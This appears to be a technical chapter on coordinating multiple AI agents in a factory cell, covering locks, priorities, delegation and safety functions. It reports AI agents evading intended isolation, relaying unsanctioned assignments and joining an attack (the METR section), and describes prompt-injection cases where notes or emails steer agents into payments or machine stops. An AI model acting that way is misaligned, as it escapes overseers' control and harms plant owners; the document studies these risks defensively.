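The log helps the plant find missing rules because it records which requests passed before something went wrong. Each new rule will probably also block some harmless requests, so an engineer should test it on past requests before putting it into service. The plant must also control who can edit the rules. If a supplier could raise the milling cell's limit from 850 to 900, its agent would not need to evade the check, so the plant should protect permission to change the rules as carefully as permission to write to the controller.

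## Several agents commanding one machine

Suppose the milling machine is running a cutter with four teeth at 8,000 revolutions a minute and a feed rate of 2,400 millimetres a minute. (The numbers are invented.) Each tooth cuts 2,400 / (8,000 × 4) = 0.075 millimetres of metal per revolution. The plant now also allows the energy agent to change the spindle speed, and because the site is short of power, the agent lowers it to 6,000. The feed rate stays the same, so each tooth cuts 2,400 / (6,000 × 4) = 0.1 millimetres. This exceeds the cutter's limit of 0.09 millimetres, and the cutter breaks.

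The plant permits a feed rate of 2,400 and a speed of 6,000, but the two together break the tool. Nobody attacked the cell, and every agent worked as intended, so separate permissions for each agent and each setting are not enough to protect the machine.

The limits would be enough only if the plant narrowed them a lot. If the speed may drop to 6,000 at any time, the feed rate may never exceed 0.09 × 4 × 6,000 = 2,160, so the machine would have to run 10 percent slower even when power is plentiful. The energy agent also didn't save much power by lowering the speed, because at the same feed rate the machine removes as much metal per minute as before, and the cut needs nearly as much power.

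### Conflicts between agents that work correctly

A better rule limits the cut per tooth directly by blocking any change that would take it above 0.09 millimetres. But even this rule can fail if the software checks a command against stale data, which has changed since the software read it. Suppose the speed is 8,000 and the feed rate is 2,000. The process agent requests a feed rate of 2,400, which would give 0.075 millimetres per tooth. The energy agent requests a speed of 6,000, which would give 0.083. If the software checks both requests before carrying out either, both pass, and each tooth again cuts 0.1 millimetres. To prevent this, the software has to finish checking and writing one request before it checks the next.

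Agents' goals conflict when no setting satisfies all of them. For example, a batch may need a feed rate of 2,200 to be ready by four o'clock, while the power limit allows only 1,900. Better data or faster messages won't resolve this conflict. Somebody has to decide whether a late batch or a higher load costs the plant more.

Oscillation occurs when agents keep undoing each other's changes. Suppose the site's load is 502 kilowatts and the energy agent's target is 500. The energy agent slows the cut by a quarter, which saves 4 kilowatts. The load is now 498, below the target, so the process agent restores the old settings, the load returns to 502, and the cycle starts again. Each change can leave a mark on the metal. The usual remedy is to use two thresholds with a gap between them. If the energy agent slows the cut above 500 kilowatts but allows the old settings only below 490, the cycle stops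 because the gap is wider than the 4-kilowatt difference between the two settings.

In a deadlock, each agent holds something that another one needs, and none can continue. For example, the scheduling agent might reserve the robot to load a new blank and then wait for the machine, while the process agent has reserved the machine to have a finished bracket measured and is waiting for the robot to take the bracket out. Reserving the machine and robot in a fixed order prevents this. If every agent that needs both must reserve the machine first, no agent can hold the robot while waiting for the machine.

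A low-priority agent can also block a high-priority one. Suppose the builder's agent has reserved the cutting settings for a low-priority test cut and needs an inspection result before it can release them. The inspection station measures the ordinary brackets first because they rank above the test. The process agent then needs to urgently correct the feed rate but can't until the test is over, so the ordinary brackets delay a correction that ranks above them. Engineers call this priority inversion, and it caused repeated computer resets on NASA's Mars Pathfinder lander in 1997. The standard remedy is to give the blocking task the priority of whatever is waiting for it, so the test piece would move to the front of the inspection queue.

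### Exclusive and shared resources

Batch plants, which make products such as medicines and paint in separate lots, have long had to share equipment. Their standard is ISA-88, and its original version, ISA's *Batch Control* (1995), had a clause on allocation and arbitration. ISA last published its text in 2010. The international counterpart, IEC's *Batch control* (2026), replaced a 1997 edition and still has such a clause, under the heading of coordination control.

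Allocation assigns a resource to a batch or a piece of equipment. Arbitration decides who gets a resource when it can't serve every request. An exclusive-use resource can serve only one user at a time, while a shared-use resource can serve several, up to its capacity. The robot in the milling cell is exclusive because it can't load two machines at once. A coolant pump that delivers 60 litres a minute is shared. If each machine needs 25 litres a minute, two can run, but a third has to wait because only 10 are left.

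GlobalSpec's *Batch Control Systems* explains that allocation marks an item as in use even if the actual use comes later. If electricity were allocated this way, the milling machine could reserve 15 kilowatts before it starts a cut, and the energy agent couldn't promise that power to the furnace until the cut ended.

The standard applies to the process industries, so a machining plant would be borrowing its concepts rather than complying with it. The plant would also have to choose its own arbitration rule, such as first come, first served or a decision by the operator. And it has to allocate speed and feed rate together, because allocation wouldn't have saved the cutter if the two had been separate resources, each with its own user.

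### How an OPC UA lock works

A lock gives one agent temporary exclusive control of a machine or some of its settings. OPC UA for Devices, the part of OPC UA that describes equipment, includes one, and IEC's *OPC unified architecture* (2025) is the current international edition of that part. According to the OPC Foundation, a lock works like this:

1. The process agent calls a method named InitLock on the machine's server. The server refuses if the machine is already locked, or if an operation is running that the lock would prevent.
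2. The server shows other software which application and user hold the lock, and how much time remains.
3. The process agent reads the speed and feed rate, works out new values and writes them. If the energy agent tries to write in the meantime, the server should reject the request with the code Bad_Locked. The energy agent can normally still read the values.
4. The process agent calls ExitLock. Only the application that took the lock can release it this way.

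A user with administrator rights can also call BreakLock. The specification advises caution because the machine may be in an inconsistent state. For example, the lock's owner may have lowered the speed but not yet the feed rate, the combination that broke the cutter.

Locking is optional, and the specification states only that writes from other applications "should" be rejected, so a plant needs to test how its machines behave. The lock also distinguishes between applications rather than agents, so if the process agent and the energy agent both reach the machine through one MCP server, the machine may treat them as a single client. Either agent could then write while the other was relying on the lock for exclusive control. To prevent this, the plant can give each agent its own connection or run a second lock in the MCP server.

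### Locks that expire and commands that arrive late

OPC UA locks expire so that an agent that crashes while holding one doesn't block the machine indefinitely. The server removes a lock after a set period of inactivity, or when the client's session times out. If the period is too short, an agent can lose its lock while its model is still generating an answer, but a longer period leaves the machine idle for longer after a crash.

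Any request from the lock's owner to the locked machine restarts the timer. The server also keeps renewing the lock while the client subscribes to the machine's values. An agent whose model has hung could therefore keep its lock indefinitely if the software around the model keeps the subscription open. The orchestrator should also limit the total time an agent can hold a lock. When that limit is reached, a person or a supervised program should check the machine and break the lock.

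Letting locks expire creates another problem, which *How to do distributed locking* (Kleppmann, 2016) illustrates with shared files. A program takes a lock and then pauses until after the lock has expired. A second program takes the lock and changes the file. The first program then resumes without detecting the expiry and overwrites the change. Checking the time just before writing doesn't prevent this, because the program can pause between the check and the write. The network can also delay a message sent before the lock expired. Kleppmann cites an incident at GitHub in which messages arrived about 90 seconds late.

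The remedy is to give each new lock a higher number than the last and attach that number to every command sent under the lock. The machine, or a gateway in front of it, rejects any command with a lower number than the highest it has received. etcd, a program that many companies use to coordinate servers, comes with a demonstration of the same fault and remedy.

In the milling cell, it would work like this:

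1. The process agent gets lock 33 and starts to work out a new feed rate.
2. Its model takes too long, and the lock expires.
3. The energy agent gets lock 34, lowers the speed to 6,000 and the feed rate to 1,800, and releases the lock.
4. The process agent finally sends a feed rate of 2,400, with the number 33.
5. The gateway has already accepted commands with the number 34, so it refuses this one, and the cutter survives.

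OPC UA handles part of this without numbers. In Kleppmann's example, one service grants the locks and another stores the file, but an OPC UA server does both jobs, so it should refuse the late command if it arrived while the energy agent still held its lock. This protection ends at step 3, when the energy agent releases the lock. The server would then accept the late command from any agent with permission to write.

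InitLock returns only a status code, so a plant has to number the locks itself. A gateway that issues the locks is a sensible place to do this, because it can refuse number 33 as soon as it has issued 34, without waiting for the new owner's first command. This works only if every command passes through the gateway, including those from the builder's remote connection.

Only some locks need this protection. Kleppmann separates locks that save effort from locks that keep data correct. If two agents accidentally run the same simulation, the plant loses some computing time, so a simple lock that occasionally fails is good enough. A lock on cutting settings has to be much more reliable.

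### One owner for coupled settings

Locks make agents take turns, but they don't make an agent consider the settings it isn't changing. The energy agent could take the lock, lower the speed to 6,000, release the lock and still break the cutter. It's safer to allow only one program to write the speed and feed rate, and to have the other agents send it their requirements.

Suppose the energy agent requests a quarter less cutting power. The owner proceeds as follows:

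1. It calculates a matching pair of settings. A speed of 6,000 and a feed rate of 1,800 keep the cut per tooth at 0.075 millimetres.
2. It lowers the feed rate first. For a moment each tooth cuts only 1,800 / (8,000 × 4) = 0.056 millimetres, which is safe, though teeth that cut too little rub against the metal instead of slicing it.
3. It lowers the speed.
4. It reads both values back and reports the result to the energy agent.

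The machine now removes a quarter less metal per minute, so each cut needs about a quarter less power but takes a third longer. To return to full power, the owner reverses the order, raising the speed first and the feed rate last.

The same calculation should include the operator's feed override. At a speed of 8,000, turning the override up to 120 percent gives a feed rate of 2,880 and exactly 0.09 millimetres per tooth, which leaves no margin.

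Ordinary code in the controller could serve as the owner, but it is hard to decide how many settings it should control. The depth of the cut and the wear on the tool also affect how much load the cutter can take, and the flow of coolant affects how hot it gets. If the plant puts all of these under one owner, that program controls the whole machine, which is roughly how machine tools worked before they had agents. A reasonable compromise is to group only the settings that can do damage in combination and let agents change the others separately.

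### When a person takes local control

A technician who steps into the cell to teach the robot a new position needs stronger protection than an OPC UA lock, which an administrator could break from another building. Robot safety standards therefore require a single point of control. While a person controls the robot locally, for example from a hand-held teach pendant, no other source can start it.

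ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the current standard for industrial robots, lists single point of control among the robot's safety functions. Its second part, which covers complete robot cells, has a section on local control, remote control and single point of control. IDEC's *Behind the ISO 10218 series safety standards updates in 2025* (2026) identifies that section as new in the latest revision.

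An older robot manual, ManualsLib's *"Single point of control" function*, describes a setup in which only one chosen device can start the robot. In one of the limited modes, the teach pendant can start a program but external equipment can't, and nobody can use the pendant to switch between internal and external control. ANSI, the American standards institute, describes a mode selector that a person can lock in each position, and each position allows only one mode. Access codes can replace the selector, but no agent should have access to them.

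Agents may also make it less clear what counts as a control device. ISO doesn't count a hand-held unit that only displays values as a control station. A tablet that only shows an agent's proposals presumably wouldn't count either, but it probably would if it had an "accept" button that moves the robot.

Single point of control stops other sources from starting the robot, but it doesn't cancel the agents' earlier requests. The scheduling agent may have requested a load before the technician took over, and that request could still be in a queue when the technician leaves. The orchestrator should cancel all locks and waiting commands when a person takes over, and read the state of the cell again afterwards, because the technician may have moved a part. If the locks are numbered, the gateway can also refuse old commands that arrive later. The plant should also block agents from making changes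 to the milling machine during the visit, since it can hurt somebody too.

### Robots from several vendors in one building

Unlike in the cases so far, the plant can't always refuse an agent's command to a mobile robot. Mobile robots carry parts between cells and often come from several vendors. Each vendor's fleet usually has its own management software, some of which accepts few or no outside commands.

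Open-RMF is open-source software that coordinates such fleets. According to OSRF's *RMF Core Overview*, each fleet reports its robots' intended routes to a central schedule. If the schedule shows a conflict, the fleets negotiate. Each fleet's manager submits its preferred routes and responds to the others' proposals with routes that accommodate them. A separate program, the judge, then picks a combination. The company that installs the system supplies the judge and so decides what counts as a good outcome.

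OSRF divides fleets into four grades by how much control the vendor allows:

| Grade | What the coordinator receives | What the coordinator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Full control | Live status | Choose each robot's path |
| Traffic light | Status and expected path | Pause and resume each robot |
| Read only | Positions and intended routes | Move other fleets out of the way |
| No interface | Nothing | Nothing, so deadlocks are likely |

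Suppose a corridor is too narrow for two robots to pass each other. A read-only robot reports that it will enter at 10:00:00 and leave 25 seconds later (the times are invented). The coordinator can't change this schedule, so it pauses a traffic-light robot at the other end and sends a full-control robot on a detour. If a pallet delays the read-only robot, the coordinator extends the pause.

If two traffic-light robots have already met in the middle of the corridor, pausing them achieves nothing, because the coordinator can't tell either to back out. Open-RMF's *Class Adapter* documents the interface for these robots, which includes an optional function that the software can call during a deadlock to report what is blocking the robot. The vendor's software or a person then has to clear the deadlock. The coordinator can avoid most deadlocks of this kind by allowing only one robot in the corridor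 at a time and pausing the others before they enter.

Doors and lifts are also harder to manage with traffic-light fleets. In *Feature and limitation of traffic-light adapter*, a discussion on the project's forum, a developer explains that Open-RMF has no built-in door or lift handling for these fleets because managing it with so little control over the robots seemed infeasible. The developer expects the vendor to have already connected the robots to the building. An installer can still write software that sends Open-RMF's door and lift messages whenever a robot needs to pass.

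OSRF allows at most one read-only fleet in any shared space, and recommends having none. A read-only fleet doesn't accept commands, but every other robot can give way to it. If robots from two such fleets meet head-on, the coordinator can't make either of them yield. OSRF's *Read-only Fleet Integration* describes read-only integration as mainly for older systems whose designers didn't expect anyone else to command the robots.

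Vendors have often offered less than full control of their robots. Brian Gerkey of Open Robotics, which developed Open-RMF, told Robotics 24/7 in *Open-RMF Addresses Growing Robotics Interoperability Needs* that the project got very limited information from them, either for technical reasons or because they were unwilling. But a factory doesn't always need full control. A user in *Full control vs traffic light with specialized fleet managers* points out that a vendor's software may plan a complicated series of deliveries better than a general coordinator. The factory can then leave that planning to the vendor and let Open-RMF pause the robots to avoid collisions. This seems sensible where robots have plenty of room to wait, but in tight corridors at least some of them would need to be able to change their route.

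The limit on read-only fleets is also useful for the milling cell. An operator who turns the feed override by hand is much like a read-only fleet, since the agents can see the change but can't refuse it. The cell can cope with one such party if everyone else adapts. If the builder's agent could also write settings that nobody else could refuse, the two could create a bad combination of settings and no coordinator could stop them.

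### Whether priority should follow trust, authority or urgency

Even with locks or negotiation, a plant needs a rule for whose request goes first. It could rank requests by its trust in the agent, the agent's authority or the request's urgency.

Letting the more trusted agent decide works when two agents answer the same question, as the process agent and the builder's agent do when they propose feed rates. The more reliable agent is more likely to be right, so the plant should ruin fewer parts by following it. This works badly when agents pursue different goals. The energy agent may have the best record on the site, but predicting electrical load well doesn't make saving power more important than finishing a mould. Two agents with nearly equal scores could also keep swapping ranks, just as they could when the orchestrator assigns work.

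Ranking by authority gives an order that everyone knows in advance and that someone at the plant is responsible for. It is the only one of the three that reliably puts the operator above the agents. However, a fixed ranking does not adjust to the situation. If the energy agent always outranks the process agent, it can spoil a finishing cut to save power, even when the saving could have waited two minutes.

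Ranking commands by urgency takes the situation into account. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the furnace needs power and each minute of delay costs 5 euros. The current cut has three minutes left, and slowing it now would ruin a 100-euro bracket. Waiting would cost only 15 euros, so the cut should finish first. If waiting would instead push the site over its contracted load and incur a 2,000-euro charge, the plant should slow the cut and lose the bracket.

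Open-RMF handles urgent tasks fairly bluntly. A robot responding to an emergency can deliberately enter a conflicting route in the schedule, which forces a negotiation, and the installer can set the judge to favour the high-priority robot every time. This is reasonable for real emergencies, but it would soon lose its value if every fleet could declare its own tasks urgent, as a supplier whose agent competes for machine time has an obvious reason to do.

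The orchestrator should therefore calculate urgency itself from due dates and costs in the plant's records. It should also raise a request's priority the longer it waits, because otherwise a steady supply of urgent jobs could delay an ordinary one forever.

Urgency seems the best way to order requests, provided that rules of authority already determine which requests an agent may make and who decides when goals conflict. Trust is more useful earlier, when the orchestrator chooses an agent and decides how closely to check its work. An urgent request from an unreliable agent still needs a check, even if the check delays it by a few seconds.

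## How an agent can act beyond its own authority

Locks, priorities and request checks apply to the agent that sends a command. That agent may be acting on a request from another agent that has no permission to send the command itself. A plant can therefore set every agent's permissions correctly and still let an agent cause an action that it isn't permitted to take.

### The compiler that destroyed the billing records

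Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, after Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988). Hardy tells a "nearly true story" from the late 1970s about Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Its customers could run a compiler, which translates source code into a form the computer can execute, and name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler collected statistics in a system directory that also held the billing records, so Tymshare gave it permission to write files there.

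One user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The user did not have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the write and Tymshare lost its billing information.

It's hard to say where the mistake was. According to Hardy, the code that wrote the output was correct until the compiler got its extra permission. Blocking the name of the billing file would have left other sensitive files exposed, and blocking the whole directory would have stopped people with good reasons to write there. Tymshare then let the compiler specify whether it was using its own rights or the user's, but some programs soon needed more than two choices.

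According to Hardy, this happened because the compiler had authority from two sources and no way to keep them apart. He preferred capabilities, references that both identify a file and carry permission to use it. With these, the user would have to give the compiler a capability for the output file. A user with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it, so the trick would fail.

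### A maintenance note that stops the machine

Suppose the builder's agent may file maintenance notes about the milling machine but may not stop it. The scheduling agent reads the notes when it plans, and the plant now also allows it to take the machine out of production. One evening the builder's agent writes that a spindle bearing is close to failure and that the machine should stand still until a service visit. The scheduling agent complies, and the machine is idle for 16 hours. At 90 euros an hour, this costs 1,440 euros. (All the numbers for the cell in this section are invented.)

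The log shows a valid command from an authorised agent, and the sender would pass Verification of Request, even though the bearing may be fine. The builder's agent may have misread a sensor, or an attacker may control the builder's server. The builder also sells service visits and may have set its agent to recommend them a little early.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines the problem as a mismatch of permissions, in which the agent that carries out an action has permission for it but the user who requested it does not. In the paper's example, an employee asks an agent to show everyone's salary. The agent can read the personnel database because it does administrative work, but it should apply the employee's permissions to this request.

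In the cell, that rule would be too strict because it would prevent any maintenance note from leading to a stop, and the plant collects these notes to act on them. The scheduling agent uses the plant's authority for the plant's purposes when it treats the note as evidence, compares it with the plant's own vibration data and then stops the machine. But if it stops the machine just because the note contains an instruction to do so, the builder's agent is in effect giving the orders.

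### Why rights should shrink at each step

When one agent acts for somebody else, the safe rule is to allow only what both of them may do. Suppose a shift supervisor asks the scheduling agent for three things:

| Action | Supervisor may order it | Scheduling agent may do it | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the milling machine out of production | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shut down the furnace | Yes | No | No |
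| Call the robot's load skill | No | Yes | No |

If only the agent's rights counted, the supervisor could move the robot by asking the agent to, and if only the supervisor's counted, the agent could shut down a furnace whose state it can't read.

The same rule applies to longer chains. Each agent may pass on only rights that it has received for the task, and should pass on only those that the next agent needs. For a suspected bearing fault, the chain could look like this:

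1. The supervisor allows the scheduling agent to hold the milling machine's queue and to obtain a diagnosis from the machine's vibration data, until 14:00.
2. The scheduling agent asks the builder's agent for the diagnosis. It passes on access to the vibration data but not the right to hold the queue.
3. The builder's agent consults a bearing manufacturer's agent and passes on access to the last hour of data, for ten minutes.

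An attacker who has taken over the bearing manufacturer's agent can read only an hour of vibration data. If every agent had passed on all its rights, the attacker could also hold up production. *DelegateGuard* (2026) attributes the problem more to subtasks that inherit more authority than they need and keep it for too long than to malicious text by itself.

When rights can only shrink at each handoff, the scheduling agent must hold the right to read vibration data before it can pass that right on, even though it has no use for the data. An orchestrator at the head of every chain would therefore hold nearly every permission in the plant, making it the most valuable target for an attacker. The plant can avoid this with a separate grant service, a conventional program that issues each grant directly to the agent that needs it and records who requested it.

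Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, built a similar service. It starts from a person's permission and issues a new digital token at each handover. The new token is never broader than the last, works only for the agent that receives it and soon expires. The service also checks every tool call, without using a language model. In 2,000 random scenarios with 8,100 possible actions, a compromised agent at the end of a chain could carry out 1.5 actions on average. When the agents passed along one broad credential instead, the compromised agent could carry out all 8,100.

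Dantuluri and Sundi work for a company that sells this kind of product, and they built the unprotected system themselves to represent common practice. The figure of 1.5 mainly reflects how narrow they made the simulated tasks. The more useful result is that the figure depends on the task, not the size of the plant.

Dantuluri and Sundi also examined four widely used tools for building agents. LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen had no built-in limits on delegation, though none of them claims to be an authorisation system. MCP's authorisation rules give partial protection but don't narrow an agent's rights when it delegates to another. They ran the attack only on LangGraph and judged the others from their code or specification.

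An agent that lacks a permission could also launch a new agent that has it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes this problem, as well as sub-agents that keep running after their creator has stopped. A new agent's permissions should therefore never exceed its creator's, and should end when its creator's permissions end.

None of this solves the case of the maintenance note, because the scheduling agent has permission to stop the machine. A service that only enforces permissions would let the command through.

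### How free text hides the requester

Tymshare's compiler at least received the file name as a separate input, whereas a language-model agent usually receives its instructions, the notes and the messages from other agents as one stretch of text. If a note claims that production management has approved a stop for tonight, the agent cannot tell from the text whether that is true.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes such a request in an office. A user asks an orchestrator to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One email contains a request for payment, which the orchestrator passes to a finance agent without mentioning that the user granted only read access. The finance agent has a valid credential, so the payment goes through. The payment service can verify which program called it, but it can't detect that the request came from an email.

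Honest agents can also leave out who made a request when they summarise it. For example, the builder's agent writes, "We suggest stopping the machine for inspection." The process agent condenses this to "Machine needs to stop", and the orchestrator tells the scheduling agent, "Stop the machine", so the scheduling agent receives a supplier's suggestion as an order from the orchestrator.

Language models are poor at catching this. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* notes that developers generally don't train them to question the authority behind an instruction. *DelegateGuard* reports that researchers have repeatedly shown that outside text can redirect agents and that groups of agents can leak private information even with access control.

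### What happens when agents trust each other more

An agent that questions every message is harder to misuse but also harder to work with. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) studied this trade-off in information sharing in *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*. In each test, one agent held sensitive data and another asked it for help. For example, a project manager's agent might need a team's total salary cost for a budget, but not the individual salaries.

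The researchers set the first agent's trust in the second to low (0.1), default (0.5) or high (0.9). They collected 1,488 conversations from 19 scenarios, using four models and three orchestration frameworks. Their main measure was the over-exposure rate, the share of conversations in which the final answer went beyond the minimum necessary information. These are the averages in one of the frameworks, AgentScope:

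| Model | Low trust | Default trust | High trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 5% | 34% | 41% |
| DeepSeek | 12% | 42% | 50% |
| Qwen | 13% | 37% | 56% |
| Llama-3-8B | 5% | 22% | 71% |

A second measure, authorization drift, is the variance of the three rates, so it shows how strongly a model responds to the trust setting. Drift was 0.078 for Llama and 0.024 for GPT. A model with low drift can still disclose too much at every trust level. In the AutoGen framework, DeepSeek had a drift of only 0.007, but it disclosed too much in 38 percent of conversations even at low trust.

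The average rate rose with trust for every model, but individual scenarios varied. In one, DeepSeek's rate fell from 80 percent at low trust to 40 percent at high trust. The rate was 41 percent for unexpected or urgent requests, which was above average, and 20 percent for impersonation and other openly malicious requests. This pattern is worrying for factories because a breakdown makes many honest requests urgent.

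Xu and colleagues also report the other half of the paradox, that higher trust made the agents complete more tasks, but the evidence for it is much weaker. The success rates they give for Llama (0.05, 0.22 and 0.71) are the same as its over-exposure rates, and the chart they cite for success plots over-exposure. This may be a simple error. Success and over-exposure are also hard to separate in some scenarios. In one, a warehouse is on fire and an employee needs the door code to rescue the gold, so revealing the code seems to both complete the task and break the rule.

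The study's design also produces part of the effect, because raising the trust setting relaxed the rules on when the agent should refuse and how much detail it should give. The study therefore can't show how much agents would disclose if trust changed only their attitude to a colleague.

The direction of the result probably carries over to machine commands, but the percentages don't. A model that gives a trusted colleague more information than necessary may well ask fewer questions before accepting that colleague's request to stop a machine. But the researchers switched off all tools and network access, so no agent in the study carried out an action. A command also has to pass any checks between the agent and the machine before it takes effect, while a secret is out as soon as the agent reveals it.

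This study set trust directly instead of estimating it from an agent's record. A plant should still be careful about putting trust scores into its agents' prompts, because "the builder's agent scores 0.95" might have the same effect as telling the scheduling agent to believe whatever the builder's agent writes. It is safer to keep the scores in the orchestrator's code, where they affect which agent gets a task, or to use them for permissions, as Trust-Gated Capability Control does.

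Xu and colleagues tested two defences. Splitting sensitive information among several agents cut Llama's rate at high trust from 71 to 38 percent, but raised it at low trust from 5 to 15 percent because the researchers counted the extra exchanges as slight exposure. Adding a guardian agent that reviewed answers before they were sent cut the high-trust rate to 36 percent. These are big improvements at high trust, but a defence that fails in more than a third of those cases can't be a machine's only protection.

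### Two real incidents reported in August 2026

These incidents are relevant because one involved software disguised as something harmless, and the other involved agents that took instructions from a source with no authority over them. Neither was a failure of a factory orchestrator.

*Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (AA26-231A) is a 2026 warning from the US agencies NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA. Hostile groups were using AI to write scripts that looked like legitimate monitoring tools but could both read and change a controller's memory and program. They searched for controllers that were exposed to the internet or poorly protected. The agencies believe the groups were exploring targets and preparing for later disruption.

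The attackers connected to controllers directly, so they didn't need a deputy. But giving a program write access because it appears to be a monitoring tool is a similar mistake to obeying a note because it appears to be about maintenance. Monitoring normally requires only read access. The five agencies recommend write protection and accepting connections only from authorised engineering computers. They also warn that owners may not realise that a service provider's remote access has exposed their controllers, which is a good reason to examine the connection the builder's agent uses.

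A week later, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It examines a cybersecurity test that OpenAI ran in July. OpenAI had intended to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found that they could exchange messages through a shared service for installing software, and they sent more than 70,000 messages and files through it. About 700 of those agents went on to take part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

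One agent sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, although nobody had put it in charge. Many of the recipients then divided up the work and passed it on. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received an assignment that traced back to the first agent. These figures are estimates because METR had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable, and its data missed a small part of the activity.

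The test involved no factory equipment, and many of the agents had an unusual reason to cooperate, because their tasks were impossible to complete. But the route they used could exist in any plant. The milling cell's agents could pass messages through maintenance notes, job comments or file names, even if the plant blocked all direct messages between them.

### Signed origins and their limits

The most direct defence is to attach a signed record to every request, naming the original requester, the task and each agent that has passed the request on. A gateway in front of the machine can then use the record to work out which rights they all share, and ignore any claims in the request's text. If the record on the scheduling agent's stop command names the builder's agent as the original requester, the gateway refuses the command.

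*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends giving human supervisors a readable form for each handover that states the objective, sender, receiver and task. It also recommends checking authorisation again at every privileged action, especially after a delay or a retry. For example, a supervisor who approved a stop at noon may have withdrawn the approval by two o'clock.

Checking a signature takes almost no time. Dantuluri and Sundi measured about 2.6 millionths of a second per decision, while a model may need seconds to answer. Most of the work is in issuing keys to every agent, replacing them regularly and putting gateways in front of old controllers that can't check signatures. The signature also proves only which identity sent the request. When Dantuluri and Sundi let an attacker present a victim's identity, the victim's stolen token worked.

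It is harder to determine where a decision came from. The scheduling agent may have read 40 notes and three orders before it stopped the machine. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk proved that capabilities prevent many confused deputy attacks but not all, because an outsider can influence what a deputy does without naming the target. In the cell, a note might report that a bearing has reached 95 degrees and not mention stopping the machine. The scheduling agent would still stop it, because it has a rule to stop at 90.

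Rajani and colleagues showed that capabilities alone would be sufficient if programs obeyed certain restrictions, but these restrictions would make their programming language useless for almost all practical purposes. Their alternative is origin tracking, which records where each value came from and what influenced it. This works well for ordinary code, but with a language model, anything in the prompt may have influenced the answer. A single note from the builder's agent would therefore mark every decision in that turn as partly the builder's. The tracking would be more precise if the model assessed each note in a separate call, with nothing else in the prompt, but this would require more calls.

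### Separating data from instructions

The plant can also stop the scheduling agent from reading the notes directly. A second model, which has no permissions, reads each note and fills in a form with fields for the machine, the component, the measured value and the urgency. Conventional software passes only the form to the scheduling agent. The form has no field for "take the machine out of production", so the instruction doesn't reach the agent.

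Using a form also removes useful details. If a note records that the noise began after a collision on Tuesday, and the form has no field for this, the scheduling agent never receives that information. Somebody also has to maintain the form. A false measurement such as "95 degrees" still fits the form, so the software should check it against a reading from a sensor that the builder's agent doesn't control.

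A simpler approach is to tell the scheduling agent in its prompt that notes are information, not orders. This may help, but it depends on the model following the prompt and ignoring any orders in the notes.

### Narrow grants and a short hold

The plant doesn't need to give the scheduling agent standing permission to take the machine out of production for 16 hours. It could let a maintenance note trigger a 30-minute hold and require confirmation from the operator or the plant's vibration data for anything longer.

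Suppose one note in five is wrong, and a bearing that fails while the machine is running causes 20,000 euros of damage. If the note is right, the chance of this happening in the next half hour is 1 percent. The plant has three options, with these expected costs per note:

- Stop the machine at once for the full 16 hours: 0.2 × 1,440 = 288 euros in unnecessary downtime.
- Keep cutting while somebody checks: 0.8 × 0.01 × 20,000 = 160 euros in damage.
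- Hold the machine while somebody checks: 0.2 × 45 = 9 euros in unnecessary downtime.

The hold adds no downtime when the note is right, since the machine has to stop anyway. It is only better if someone is there to check within half an hour. If nobody works at night, the plant has to decide beforehand whether the machine resumes or stays idle until morning.

This arrangement gives the builder's agent its own authority to stop the machine for half an hour by filing a note. Thirty-two notes in a row would again stop the machine for 16 hours, so the plant should limit the agent to one hold per shift. This is still better than the original arrangement, which unintentionally gave the agent unlimited power to stop the machine.

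### Limits on who may address whom

Four agents that can all write to one another have 4 × 3 = 12 one-way connections. The plant can remove any that have no purpose, such as the one from the builder's agent to the energy agent. It can also require all messages to go through the orchestrator, but the orchestrator then becomes the deputy for every other agent, so its permissions need even more care. METR's findings suggest that the plant should also check which agents can write to shared databases and folders, and which read them.

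Agents that can't talk to one another also miss problems, as the peer-to-peer agents missed the broken conveyor in the Munich simulation. A plant could let all agents broadcast facts in a fixed format, such as "conveyor section 3 has not moved", but let only a few send requests. A false broadcast could still lead another agent to act, so broadcasts about a machine's state should come from that machine's sensors wherever possible.

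## Safety functions that agents may not override

Narrow grants and signed requests make harmful commands less likely, but some will still get through, because a request check can't catch a case that nobody wrote a rule for. Factories therefore protect people with safety functions that keep working even if the agents, the orchestrator and the checks all fail.

### Hazards, risks and integrity levels

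Functional safety is the part of a machine's safety that depends on a control system acting correctly. It includes a milling machine door that stops the spindle when somebody opens it, but not a steel wall around the machine, which protects people without a control system.

Engineers begin with the hazards, which the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), defines as possible sources of injury or damage to health. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. To reduce risk, manufacturers must first try to design the hazard out, then add guards and protective devices against what remains, and only then rely on warnings, training and protective clothing. A mill needs a cutter, so the manufacturer has to enclose it and can't use a warning sign instead.

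A safety function carries out one of these protective measures. IEC 61508, the international standard for functional safety, grades safety functions by how rarely they fail dangerously, leaving someone without protection when they need it. A faulty door switch that stops the spindle for no reason costs money but isn't a dangerous failure. The standard has four safety integrity levels (SIL), and functions that guard against greater risks need higher levels. The level applies to the whole function, from the sensor to the part that stops the motor.

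### From an open door to a stopped spindle

Suppose the mill's spindle takes four seconds to stop, but an operator could open the door and reach the cutter in one. (The numbers for the cell in this section are invented.) The door therefore needs a lock as well as a switch:

1. The operator presses a button to request access, and the controller stops the spindle.
2. A speed monitor confirms that the spindle has stopped, and only then does the lock release the door.
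3. The operator opens the door, which opens two separate contacts in the door switch.
4. A safety relay, a small device with no other job, reads both contacts. If either is open, the relay cuts off the motor's power to turn, through two separate inputs on the motor drive.
5. After the operator closes the door, the spindle stays still until somebody resets the relay and gives a new start command.

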